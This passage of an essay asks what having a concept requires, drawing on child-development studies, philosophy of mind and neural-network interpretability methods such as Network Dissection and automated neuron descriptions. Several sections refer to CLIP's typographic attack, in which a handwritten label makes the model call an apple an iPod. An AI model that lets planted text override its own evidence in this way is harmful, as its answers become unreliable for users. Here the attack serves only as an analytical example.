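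A child who had only linked the word with the drawing, and then noticed that the whisk looked similar, might also choose both items. The evidence against mere association therefore comes from the children who chose the whisk alone. In the two experiments with two-year-olds, 19 of 40 did so, and each child had only one critical trial. Toddlers also stop responding consistently if the real object differs in colour from the one in the picture. But many two-year-olds seem to take a word they have met only with a drawing as the name of the thing drawn. That is a simple case of the weighing requirement, and hardly any of them could have explained it.

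### A name against appearances

By the age of four, children will disregard an animal's appearance if someone tells them what kind of animal it is. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, showed four-year-olds sets of three pictures, such as a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark. The shark looked like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a "fish". She said that the tropical fish stayed underwater to breathe and that the dolphin came up for air, then asked how the shark breathed.

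Children chose the answer that went with the name 68% of the time, and no child consistently went by looks. Other children, who saw only the third picture and heard no facts, were right 53% of the time, which is about chance, so the first group had not already known the answers. Undergraduates given similar problems followed the category 86% of the time.

The children also had some idea of when a category matters. Gelman and Markman gave another group questions whose answers depend mostly on physical appearance, such as whether the shark weighed 20 pounds like the tropical fish or 100 pounds like the dolphin. Reliance on the category fell to 49%. Of the 20 children, four consistently went by looks, four consistently went by the category even though it was the wrong guide, and 12 showed no clear preference. So some four-year-olds choose their cue to suit the question, as the labelled apple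 requires, but most do so unreliably.

The same study contains something close to a typographic attack, although Gelman and Markman did not intend one. In a control condition, the experimenter falsely called the shark a "dolphin" and mislabeled the other sets in a similar way. The children then chose the lookalike's property 88% of the time, compared with 32% when the name had favored the other choice. The spoken word changed what they believed about the same pictures, and they could not tell the true name from the false one. Their trust was reasonable, since adults seldom lie to children about such things. But good results in this experiment show trust in a speaker as much as knowledge of what makes something a fish.

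It is also possible that a spoken word merely draws a young child's attention away from the picture. Gelman and Markman have some evidence against this. When children chose a coloured dot for the third picture, a choice unrelated to its category, they followed the name only 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. And when the experimenter used different words for the two members of a category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", children still followed the category 63% of the time. But 63% is close to 57%, so the contrast isn't decisive.

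*When Looks Are Everything* found a different pattern with invented animals. Four- and five-year-olds learned which category each animal belonged to and sorted the animals by category, even when it conflicted with appearance. When they had to infer an unseen property, they ignored the category and relied on appearance. The ability to identify something's category may therefore develop separately from the ability to infer properties from it, at least for categories that children have just learned.

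In *Looks Aren't Everything* (2007), Vikram Jaswal and Markman found that two-year-olds were often willing to accept a name for an animal or object that looked like a different familiar kind. But in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear* (2004), Jaswal found that preschoolers relied more on a surprising name if the speaker made clear that it was deliberate, for example by warning that the child wasn't going to believe it. Without such a signal, the speaker might have misspoken. The preschoolers were judging how reliable the name was as evidence, so they were not following a fixed preference for names over looks.

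Trusting the category can also be unwise. *Childhood Essentialism* (2025), an overview of research on children's belief that members of a category share hidden features, warns that the same habit encourages people to assume that categories such as "woman" and "Black" predict a great deal about what an individual is like.

### A raccoon made to look like a skunk

Gelman and Markman's experimenter told the children what each thing was, but the psychologist Frank Keil, in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), had children decide for themselves. As JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes his method, children heard that doctors had dyed a raccoon black, given it a white stripe and a fluffy tail, and put a container of foul-smelling liquid inside it. They then saw a picture of a skunk and had to say what the animal was. Other stories were about artifacts, such as a coffeepot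 that someone sawed up and rebuilt as a bird feeder. Answers scored 1 if the child said the thing had changed into something else, 2 if the child was unsure, and 3 if the child said it was still what it had been.

Artifacts provide the contrast because different facts determine what they are. *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) illustrates this with a straightened banana and a straightened boomerang. People still call the banana a banana, but they call the boomerang a stick.

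Asplin estimated Keil's averages from his graphs and ran a stricter version of the study with 15 people in each of three age groups. The scores below are for familiar natural things (mostly animals) and artifacts.

| Study | Age | Natural things | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil | About 5½ | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Keil | About 7½ | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Keil | Nearly 10 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Asplin | 7 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
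| Asplin | 10 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Asplin | Adult | 1.78 | 1.00 |

In Keil's studies, children seem to discover which cue is authoritative. At five, most are undecided or judge by appearance. By the time they are nearly ten, they think surgery doesn't change what an animal is, but still accept that a coffeepot can be altered into a bird feeder.

Asplin's results are a problem for the weighing requirement. The adults she tested were more likely to say that the animal had changed than that it hadn't. If having the concept of a raccoon requires giving priority to birth over looks, many of these adults didn't have it, which is hard to believe of anyone who can hold a conversation about raccoons.

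The interviews account for much of the difference. Asplin's interviewer followed a fixed script and did not know the hypotheses. Keil's interviewers challenged the children's answers, and according to Asplin they often told the children directly what kind of parents and babies the animal had, which is the cue that is supposed to determine what the animal is. Keil's older children showed that they would use parentage once it came up, whereas Asplin's participants had to think of it themselves.

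The participants knew more about parentage than one would think from their first answers. When Asplin asked what kind of babies the animal would have, the adults' average for familiar things rose to 2.27, and even the seven-year-olds' rose to 1.48. Eight participants, four of them adults, consistently said that the animal had changed but that its babies would be of the original kind. They may have taken "What kind of animal is it?" to be about what one would now call it, or they may have known about inheritance without thinking that it determines an animal's kind. Either way, one question about one conflict was a poor measure of what they understood.

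The explanation requirement is harder to defend. *Like father like son* reports four studies of how preschoolers explain family resemblance and concludes that they do not understand biological inheritance. A four-year-old therefore can't give the right reason why an animal born a raccoon remains one. Young children seem instead to believe that members of a kind share something hidden that determines what they are, without having a clear idea of what it is. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony called this belief a placeholder.

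### The card that changed its word

Written words give the clearest cases of children who have a concept but don't know what gives a cue its authority. Bialystok (1991), in *Letters, sounds, and symbols*, studied children of three to five who knew the alphabet but could not read. In a test later called the moving word task, an experimenter shows a child two pictures or toys, say a dog and a boat, and a card with the word "dog" on it. She tells the child what the card says and puts it beside the dog. A staged accident then moves the card to the boat, and she asks again what it says. Many children answer "boat", then "dog" again when the card is back beside the dog.

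Bialystok and Luk (2007), in *The universality of symbolic representation for reading in Asian and alphabetic languages*, gave the task to 59 four-year-olds in Canada and Hong Kong. Every child gave the right answer at the start. When the card was under the wrong picture, the Canadian children were right about 62% of the time and the Hong Kong children about 72%, but the difference was not significant. The Hong Kong children did better, however, on characters that partly resemble what they mean.

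These children know what dogs and boats are, so someone can have the concept *dog* without knowing that the letters alone determine what a card says. The children misread the word because of the object, which is the reverse of CLIP's mistake of misclassifying the object because of the word. Nobody asked them whether the boat was a dog, and nothing in their answers suggests that they would have said yes.

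A defender of the authority view can therefore reply that the experiment tests for the wrong knowledge. The children don't know what settles what a card says, but having the concept *dog* requires knowing only what settles whether something is a dog. This reply seems right to me only if the view drops any demand that the thinker understand every kind of evidence about dogs, including writing.

In *Can one written word mean many things?*, Collins and Robinson (2005) found that the mistake also depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the task. They compared the usual version, in which a toy dog called Max sneezed and knocked the card out of place, with three variations.

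| Variation | Always right, usual task | Always right, variation |
|---|---|---|
| The card starts beside the wrong toy | 28 of 56 children | 35 of 56 |
| Two cards swap places (four-year-olds) | 17 of 46 | 29 of 46 |
| The child has to make the card say the other word | 27 of 56 | 46 of 56 |

In the last variation, the card had a different word on each side. Children who believed that position determines meaning could have slid the card to the other toy, but only four did so on both trials, and 46 turned it over both times. Many children who said that a card's word had changed when the card moved evidently did not think that moving it was the way to change the word.

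Treiman, Hompluem and colleagues also found early signs of understanding in 114 children aged three to five, in *Young Children's Knowledge of the Symbolic Nature of Writing*. An experimenter read out a written word such as "puppy", and a puppet then read it as "dog". Children often said the puppet was wrong, but they were more likely to accept a new name for a drawing. The psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, in Science News' *Kids grasp words as symbols before learning to read*, calls this the first evidence that children as young as three have such an insight into print.

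So even knowledge of how writing works develops gradually. A child can show it in one task and appear to lack it in another, much as Qwen2-VL named the ink colour under one wording of the question and missed it under another. If having the concept requires weighing cues correctly, we need to specify in which tasks, and it is hard to see how to choose them without first deciding who has the concept.

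### Noticing one's own mistakes

Perhaps having a concept depends less on using the right cue than on being able to find out that one has used the wrong cue. Philosophers developed this idea partly to decide which animals have concepts.

In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), Colin Allen and Marc Hauser discuss ants that carry their dead out of the nest. The ants do this reliably, but they identify the dead by oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. If an experimenter dabs it on a live ant, its nestmates carry the struggling ant to the refuse pile, and keep doing so until it has cleaned itself. The acid works like the paper label on the apple, because the nestmates respond to it despite plenty of evidence that the ant is alive.

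Allen and Hauser conclude that telling dead ants from live ones is not enough for a concept of death. The animal also needs a representation that doesn't depend on the cues by which it recognises death. They suggest testing for such a representation by putting a familiar cue in conflict with what an animal has learned, for instance by playing a monkey the recorded calls of her dead infant. If she responded as she would to a living infant, the call would be controlling her behaviour as the acid controls the behaviour of the ants.

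In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen turned this into three conditions. It is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if:

1. it systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. it can detect some of its own errors in doing so;
3. it can learn to do better as a result of detecting them.

The word "some" makes these conditions fairly easy to meet. An animal can meet them even if it often goes by the wrong cue and never notices most of its mistakes. Allen also offers the conditions as good grounds for crediting an animal with a concept, not as a definition of having one. They support the correction requirement only indirectly, by explaining why error detection is such good evidence. An animal that changes its judgment about the same object after further investigation must be comparing its first response with something other than that response.

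Donald Davidson made a much stronger claim in *Thought and Talk* (1975). He argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, and that this requires a grasp of the difference between true and false belief. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he gave the example of someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. Davidson thought that such surprise involves recognising that one's earlier belief was false, and therefore having the concept of belief. Since he also held that the concept of belief depends on language, he denied that animals without language have beliefs.

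If Davidson is right, the correction requirement follows for anything that has concepts in the full sense. But his argument requires the ability to think about beliefs, which correction doesn't seem to need. A child who reaches into an empty biscuit tin can notice that the biscuits aren't there and look elsewhere without thinking about her own beliefs. Children usually fail standard tests of understanding false belief until they are about four. By then they have spent two years learning words, asking for things and complaining when they get something else. Denying them all concepts because they can't yet think about beliefs would preserve Davidson's theory but leave most of what they do unexplained.

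Allen's weaker version avoids this problem, because detecting an error needn't involve a theory of errors. For example, one of Asplin's adult participants was shown an unfamiliar animal that doctors had made to look like a koala, and first called it a koala. When the interviewer asked why, the participant said, "she looks like a koala, but she's probably a tazier." The question alone, without any new evidence, led the participant to reconsider which cue to go by.

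### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Both philosophers' arguments concern what a thinker can do alone. Yet people constantly use concepts whose application they leave to someone else.

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still referred to elms when he said "elm", because he was using the word as people who can tell the trees apart use it. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, but only a few need to know how to test for gold. If someone had hung a sign reading "beech" on an elm, Putnam would have had no grounds to doubt the sign and could not have explained what made it wrong.

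Putnam himself said that his *concept* of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech, which complicates the example. By "concept" he meant what was in his head, and he was arguing that this doesn't determine what a word refers to. A defender of the authority view could take him at his word and say that he had two words and one concept. It seems more natural to say that he had two concepts and knew very little about either kind of tree, because he knew that elms are not beeches. If *elm* and *beech* had been one concept for him, that thought would have amounted to thinking that elms are not elms. He could also wonder whether a disease of elms would spread to beeches, and then ask somebody.

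Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it is painful, that he has it in his wrists and fingers, and that it is common among older people. He then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

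Burge holds that the man had beliefs about arthritis all along, one of them false. The man fails the weighing requirement in this case, because he judged by the character of the pain when he should have judged by its location. He also fails the explanation requirement altogether, because he could not have said what arthritis is. But he does correct his mistake once the doctor points it out.

Critics reply that the man had a concept of his own, covering a wider range of complaints, and was wrong only about the word. On this reading his belief about his thigh may even have been true. But the man himself responds to the doctor's remark by concluding that he was mistaken about what was wrong with him, not just about what a word means. Burge holds that partial understanding is enough for having a concept, but he accepts that the person has to understand something. If someone thinks that an orangutan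 is a kind of fruit drink, nobody would report that person as believing that orangutans are refreshing.

### Is deferring a way of knowing?

A defender of the authority view could reply that deferring to experts is one way of meeting the requirement. The man with arthritis knows that his doctor is the authority, and Putnam knew that botanists were.

One difficulty is that the man would take questions about gout, shingles and sciatica to the same doctor, so knowing that doctors settle such questions can't distinguish his concept of arthritis from his concept of gout. The authority view requires knowing what makes something arthritis, and someone who knows only whom to ask doesn't know that.

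Deference can also be blind. CLIP follows a written label on an apple regardless of who wrote it or why, so if following a label counted as knowing which cue is authoritative, the typographic attack would be evidence that CLIP knows this. The reply therefore works only if deference is selective, as when a person trusts a botanist over a prankster, or a deliberate statement over a slip of the tongue. Jaswal's preschoolers had begun to defer selectively. But choosing between speakers is another case of weighing cues, and people can choose badly, for instance by trusting a confident quack, without losing the concept of the disease they are asking about.

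There may also be nobody to defer to. Putnam argued that the ancient Greek word for gold already referred to gold, although some other metal might have passed every test Archimedes could perform. If he had called such a metal gold, later chemists would have been right to say he was mistaken. Nobody in his community knew what made something gold, so deferring to others could not have supplied that knowledge. The Greeks could still be willing to treat their own tests as fallible. A child's placeholder involves the same willingness, since it leaves room for discovering that looks were misleading.

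So the reply succeeds only by changing the requirement. A person who defers sensibly doesn't know what settles the matter, but would give up a judgement if the right sort of evidence or person contradicted it. This is the correction requirement, extended to allow correction with other people's help.

### Which versions survive?

The explanation requirement fails because preschoolers, Burge's patient and the ancient Greeks all had concepts but could not state the conditions for applying them. Being able to say what makes something an apple is a sign of expertise, and most people are experts on very few of the things they can think about.

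The weighing requirement also fails as a general demand, because Asplin's adults and Putnam in his elm example would not meet it. A weaker version is harder to reject. If someone called a thing an apple whenever it had "apple" written on it, and never otherwise, regardless of the question or what else was in view, there would be little reason to credit them with the concept *apple* rather than *labelled "apple"*. Some sensitivity to other evidence therefore seems necessary, even if someone with the concept often gives that evidence too little weight.

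The correction requirement holds up best if it takes Allen's modest form and allows for help from others. It explains why the pre-readers, the man with arthritis and the child who called her shaven father "Uncle Albert" all seem to have the concepts they misapply, whereas the ants don't. Fodor would still reject it, as he would any requirement about what someone knows or can do. The requirement also has to concern what a person is capable of, since a stubborn patient who refused to believe the doctor would still have thoughts about arthritis.

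If a model calls the labelled apple an iPod, the important evidence is then what it does after the mistake. CLIP can't look again, but we could tell a conversational model that a child had been sticking labels on things, without hinting at what the object was. If it then changed its answer to "apple", it might have reconsidered the evidence, or it might have taken the remark as a sign that the user wanted a different answer. Making the same remark about a correctly labelled iPod would help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that was reconsidering the evidence should keep its answer. Allen's third condition suggests also showing the model a labelled pear and a labelled tin, to see whether it now distrusts the writing on both or only on the pear, where it can check the label by looking.

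## What does a concept label on a unit claim, and how is it tested?

Researchers usually name a model's units by looking at what makes each one fire. A name such as "spider" can mean anything from "this unit was active on some pictures of spiders" to "this unit is the network's concept of a spider". How strong a reading is justified depends partly on how the researchers arrived at the name.

### Matching units to outlined objects

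In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared where a unit is active in a picture with where an object had been marked. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for nearly 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of these labels are drawn pixel by pixel.

For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The positions above the threshold form a region *M*, and the pixels that belong to a category form a region *L*. The unit's score for that category is the *intersection over union*:

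IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

The sums run over the images, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a region. Suppose a unit is active on 120 pixels of a photograph, the spider covers 200, and the two regions share 80. The union then has 120 + 200 − 80 = 240 pixels, and the score is 80/240, or 0.33. The unit gets the name of its highest-scoring category if that score is above 0.04.

This cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain the choice, and that even their best examples score no more than 0.3. The scores are low partly because the 0.5% threshold keeps the active region small. If spiders filled 5% of all pixels, a unit active only on spiders could score at most 0.1. A low score may therefore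 reflect the object's size as well as a poor match.

Bau and colleagues also showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether the unit's name described most of them. For units in the last layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some disagreements are hard to settle with the images available. For example, the method called one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both names fit the stripes of a crosswalk, but if the unit detects horizontal lines, it should also respond to a window blind.

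A unit that responds to both an object and its name would cause a different problem. Broden's categories cover what is visible, not what a piece of writing refers to. Suppose the spider unit is also active on 100 pixels of the handwritten word "spider" in a second picture. None of those pixels counts as a spider, so the union grows to 340 and the score falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The unit is still called "spider", and its response to the word shows up only as a slight loss of accuracy. The second picture might not count at all, because the sums skip images that have no labels of the relevant type.

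### Descriptions written by a language model

A fixed list of categories limits what the method can find. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron they studied in GPT-2, 307,200 in all. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, outline the first step. An "explainer" model receives passages together with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short account of what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 then tries to predict the activations from this description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the actual ones *a*:

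score = cov(*s*, *a*) / (σₛσₐ)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activity. The OpenAI team reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

Even a high score can be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that it comes from only ten passages, five in which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that fires only for "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the test can detect this only if "2001" turns up. If one passage in 10,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

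1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%

so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

GPT-2 receives only text, but researchers describe the features of vision-language models similarly. If a feature's strongest responses all come from photographs of spiders, the explainer will probably write "spiders". Randomly chosen inputs will hardly ever include a spider in any form, so the score won't measure whether the feature also responds to the written name. The description is also ambiguous, because "spiders" could mean pictures of them, mentions of them or both. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions, which makes those descriptions hard to refute, since "things related to spiders" fits the animal, its name, Spider-Man and arguably a cobweb.

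Newer tests are more demanding. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write descriptions and each tests the other's. For each feature, the evaluation uses up to 50 passages that activate it at various strengths and 50 random passages that don't. A harder version uses passages in which the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active, which for a spider feature might be passages about scorpions. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which researchers also used for the Jennifer Aniston unit. However, such a test would include a picture of the word "spider" only if somebody thought to add one.

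### Four claims behind one word

The name "spider" can make four claims, each of which includes the ones above it in this table.

| What the name claims | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires for spiders | Sensitivity: it responds to spiders of many kinds in many renderings | Spiders that leave it silent |
| The unit fires only for spiders | Specificity: whatever activates it is nearly always a spider | Responses to scorpions, cobwebs or Spider-Man |
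| The network uses the unit to represent spiders | Intervention: changing its activity changes how the network deals with spiders, and little else | The network deals with spiders equally well without it |
| The unit is the concept of a spider | Conflict images: the network goes by the evidence that settles the question, and the unit contributes to its answer | Answers that follow a false label whatever the question |

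Researchers first have to decide what the label refers to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every description as a hypothesis and notes that different hypotheses require different tests. A feature for a grammatical contrast should respond to it whichever words express it, but a feature for a particular word need not respond to synonyms. Similarly, if a unit ignores photographs of spiders, that counts against the label "spider" but not against "the word 'spider'". The survey also recommends checking whether a description fits unrelated features equally well, because if it does, it provides little information about any of them.

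### How well do labels predict firing?

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that the description covered and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They calculated

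precision = strings that are covered and activate the neuron / all covered strings

recall = strings that are covered and activate the neuron / all strings that activate the neuron

The researchers treat the description as a prediction about the neuron, so precision here measures sensitivity and recall measures specificity. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons failed to fire for about a third of what their descriptions covered, and the descriptions left out half of what made the neurons fire. The F1 score, which combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.

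One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not for "Thursday" in one about grocery shopping. It also fired during a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as responding to "color-related words", didn't fire for "magenta". Within this group, GPT-4's scores barely correlated with F1 scores (−0.1), but the group was selected for high GPT-4 scores, which left little variation to correlate.

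The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Such a description can still miss many weak responses, as happened with CLIP's East Africa neuron. But a reader who sees only the description "days of the week" can't tell that it applies just to the strongest responses.

Sparse autoencoder features can have the same fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on newly generated passages that were meant to activate them. Eight features did not respond to any of their passages, even though their descriptions scored over 0.9. For three of these, the problem may have been the passages, because they opened with the text that was supposed to activate the feature. Other features responded reliably despite poor description scores, and most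 of them looked interpretable on inspection. Scoring how well a description separates known examples therefore can't replace testing whether the unit responds to new ones.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because the studies use different measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists the measures used in earlier studies, including recall alone, precision alone, F1, intersection over union and several kinds of correlation. A bad label can score well when a study uses only one of Huang's two measures. If a unit responds to both spiders and their written name, the label "photographs of spiders" gets perfect precision because everything it covers activates the unit, even though it leaves out the written name. The label "anything at all" gets perfect recall but also covers inputs that don't activate the unit.

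### Does the network use the unit?

A unit could track spiders perfectly without affecting anything the network does. To test for an effect, Huang and colleagues used an *interchange intervention*, which replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

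The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. They swapped neurons in groups of different sizes, choosing them at random, by how confidently their descriptions mentioned the right concept, or by how well their activity matched the relevant words. Swapping neurons chosen by description changed the answers about as often as swapping random ones, except for numbers, where it changed them somewhat more often. Swapping neurons chosen by activity had much larger effects. The network therefore used neurons that carried the information, but GPT-4's descriptions identified them poorly. Even the best groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

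Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability, propose separate scores for three kinds of causal evidence. A unit's *necessity* for a task is the share of performance that the network loses when researchers replace the unit's activation with a neutral value:

necessity = 1 − performance without the unit / normal performance

A unit's *sufficiency* is the share of task performance that remains when only that unit keeps its normal activity. Its causal *specificity* is the size of its effect on one task divided by the sum of its effects on all the tasks tested.

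Suppose that removing a network's "spider" unit lowers its accuracy at naming pictured spiders from 80% to 60%, and at reading the word "spider" from 90% to 45%. The unit's necessity is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25 for naming spiders and 0.5 for reading the word. If these are the only tasks, its specificity for naming spiders is 20/(20 + 45), or about 0.31. The network uses the unit when it sees a spider, but "the word 'spider'" would describe the unit's main effect better, which testing only the naming task would not reveal.

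The network may use the information even when the effect is small. Barez and colleagues note that other parts of the network may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

### Fodor's conditions as unit tests

Programmers write unit tests to check that each part of a program does what it should. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of the conditions that Jerry Fodor set for concepts in his 1998 book into tests of this kind. They regard passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting those conditions.

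The researchers generated images of shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and either clean or fuzzy edges. They then tested five image networks, including two versions of CLIP, with simple classifiers that named the class or detected a single attribute.

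| Fodor's condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things in the world | When one visible attribute changes, the name should change with it | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| The same concept recurs in different thoughts | A detector for "vertical" trained on some classes should work on others | Passed, with about 75% correct in the harder version |
| Complex concepts have separable parts | Removing information about layout should leave shape and edges intact | Largely passed |
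| Concepts are causes | Without information about layout, the network should confuse classes that differ only in layout | Failed by all five networks |

The test for recurring concepts resembles the one for cross-rendering invariance, because the detector has to find "vertical" among ovals after learning it from rectangles. Passing this test did not show that the networks used what the detector found. After Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction that best revealed the layout, the detector could no longer identify layouts, but the classifier could still tell the classes apart. The label "layout" could therefore be correct for that direction even if the classifier didn't depend on it.

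Lovering and Pavlick give two reasons why this failure may not be final. First, they removed only one direction, and removing more damaged all the attributes at once. A better tool might separate the attributes. Second, the networks might have a single representation for "dax" as a whole, besides those for its parts. If the networks compose the whole from the parts in earlier layers, the parts could still be causes. The evidence for this was mixed. The parts were recognisable in earlier layers than the whole, but in most layers a mistake about a part did not predict the matching mistake about the whole.

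They also created something close to a cue conflict. In one set of training images, 99% of each class had the same colour, so colour was almost as good a guide as shape. On test images where the two could disagree, networks pretrained on other images still named the class correctly 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. Even when colour had matched the class perfectly in training, they went by shape about half the time. In that case neither choice is a mistake, because the training images didn't show whether a dax is defined by its shape or its colour, and shape counts as correct only because the experimenters defined the classes that way.

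### Unifying different appearances

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that some features deserve comparison with human concepts. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a single feature connects the many ways one thing can appear. At the next, the model connects features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest, it has found a principle that unifies many facts.

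Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and their argument relies on much the same claims as the table above. It is important that the feature's strongest responses are specific to this bridge, because a feature for bridges or famous landmarks might also respond to it in every language and in pictures. A sceptic can still object that any system that predicts text well must contain something that correlates with the bridge, even if that thing isn't *about* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a representation must also play a causal role, and that the system must use it in a way that explains the system's success. They think the feature qualifies because turning it up made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

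The experiment supports the first half of that requirement better than the second. It shows that the feature can influence what Claude writes, but in this case it made Claude's answer false. To show that the feature helps explain Claude's successes, researchers would have to suppress it and find that Claude got worse at answering questions about the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss the idea that concepts are *normative*, meaning that they can be applied correctly or incorrectly. Whether an application is correct can't depend only on what seems right to whoever makes it. On one account, it is enough that other people can assess each application, as users and trainers constantly do with language models. On another, such as Millikan's, the standard comes from the function of an internal state. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training supplies such functions, because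 it preserves internal states that help a model succeed. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models plausibly meet the requirement on either account.

Even if training gives a feature a function, that does not show that the function is to represent the thing in the label. CLIP's spider neuron raised the same problem for Dretske's and Millikan's theories. Beckmann and Queloz add that a model learns to distinguish two things only if doing so improves its predictions. Distinguishing a thing from its written name would improve CLIP's predictions little. It would help a model that predicts text more, since a story about someone standing on the Golden Gate Bridge continues differently from one about someone looking at its name on a map.

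On their account, calling a labelled apple an iPod would misapply a concept, but need not show that the concept is missing. Knowing that a sticker doesn't change a fruit could belong to one of the higher levels of understanding, since it is a fact or principle about fruit and stickers. A defender of the authority view would reply that some such knowledge is part of having the concept of an apple. The two sides disagree more about which level this knowledge belongs to than about how the feature behaves.

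### Must a network learn human concepts?

Freiesleben is more sceptical. He examines the common argument that people use concepts to recognise things, so a network that recognises the same things must have developed the same concepts and stored them in its units. He accepts that networks work well, finds mixed evidence that they learn human concepts, and thinks they probably don't store them in individual units.

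A network could tell sweaters from shoes in several ways. It could use their overall shape, cues that people use, such as shoelaces, fine textures that people ignore, or accidents of the data, such as typical backgrounds. Networks can reuse what they have learned on new tasks, which suggests that they don't depend only on accidents. Researchers have also found directions that correspond to familiar concepts and affect classification, such as colours that help to identify fire engines. But these directions depend on the example images. If basketballs are the only orange objects in those images, a direction labelled "basketball" may stand for orange.

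On the other side, Freiesleben cites images that researchers altered to deceive networks, such as a panda that a classifier calls a gibbon because of added noise too faint for people to see. He concedes that the noise may contain textures typical of gibbons, but says the panda's shape should outweigh them. This is very close to the authority view, applied to an image without writing. The network has learned several cues that go with gibbons, but not which should count for more.

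Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or changing it takes away or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. He doubts that the units in *Network Dissection* meet the second condition. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units matched to a class reduced accuracy on that class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

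That inference is premature. If 37 units carry similar information, removing a few might do no harm because the rest still carry it, while removing all of them might do a lot of harm. Schwettmann and colleagues found that switching off thousands of neurons together greatly reduced the probability of the right caption word. But even if removing all 37 units stopped the network from recognising aeroplanes, no single unit would be *the* aeroplane concept.

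Bau and colleagues have some evidence that individual units match nameable categories much better than arbitrary directions do. When they mixed the 256 units of one layer by rotating their axes at random, which preserves all the information, 80% fewer categories matched a unit. But a network could undo the rotation in its next step and perform exactly as before, so its success doesn't depend on having such units. Freiesleben's doubts about single neurons also apply less directly to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that can involve many neurons. His two conditions could be tested on those features just as well.

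### Defining "concept" by the test

Some of this disagreement disappears if "concept" is defined broadly enough. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a separate piece of information or knowledge that can be reused and stays recognisable across cases or settings. It can be something familiar, like a dog or the colour red, but people needn't have a word for it. A feature is then a structure in a network's activations that predicts the presence or expression of a concept and causally affects it.

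This definition of "concept" already includes much of the invariance test. If a unit responds to a photograph, a drawing and a written name, and to little else, then whatever those inputs share has been identified across several contexts, which nearly makes it a concept by definition. The definition suits a survey that has to cover many methods, but it doesn't support the sufficiency view, which is a claim about what a network has to be able to do. It also doesn't determine which concept a unit represents, since "spider" and "things to do with Spider-Man" are both reusable pieces of information.

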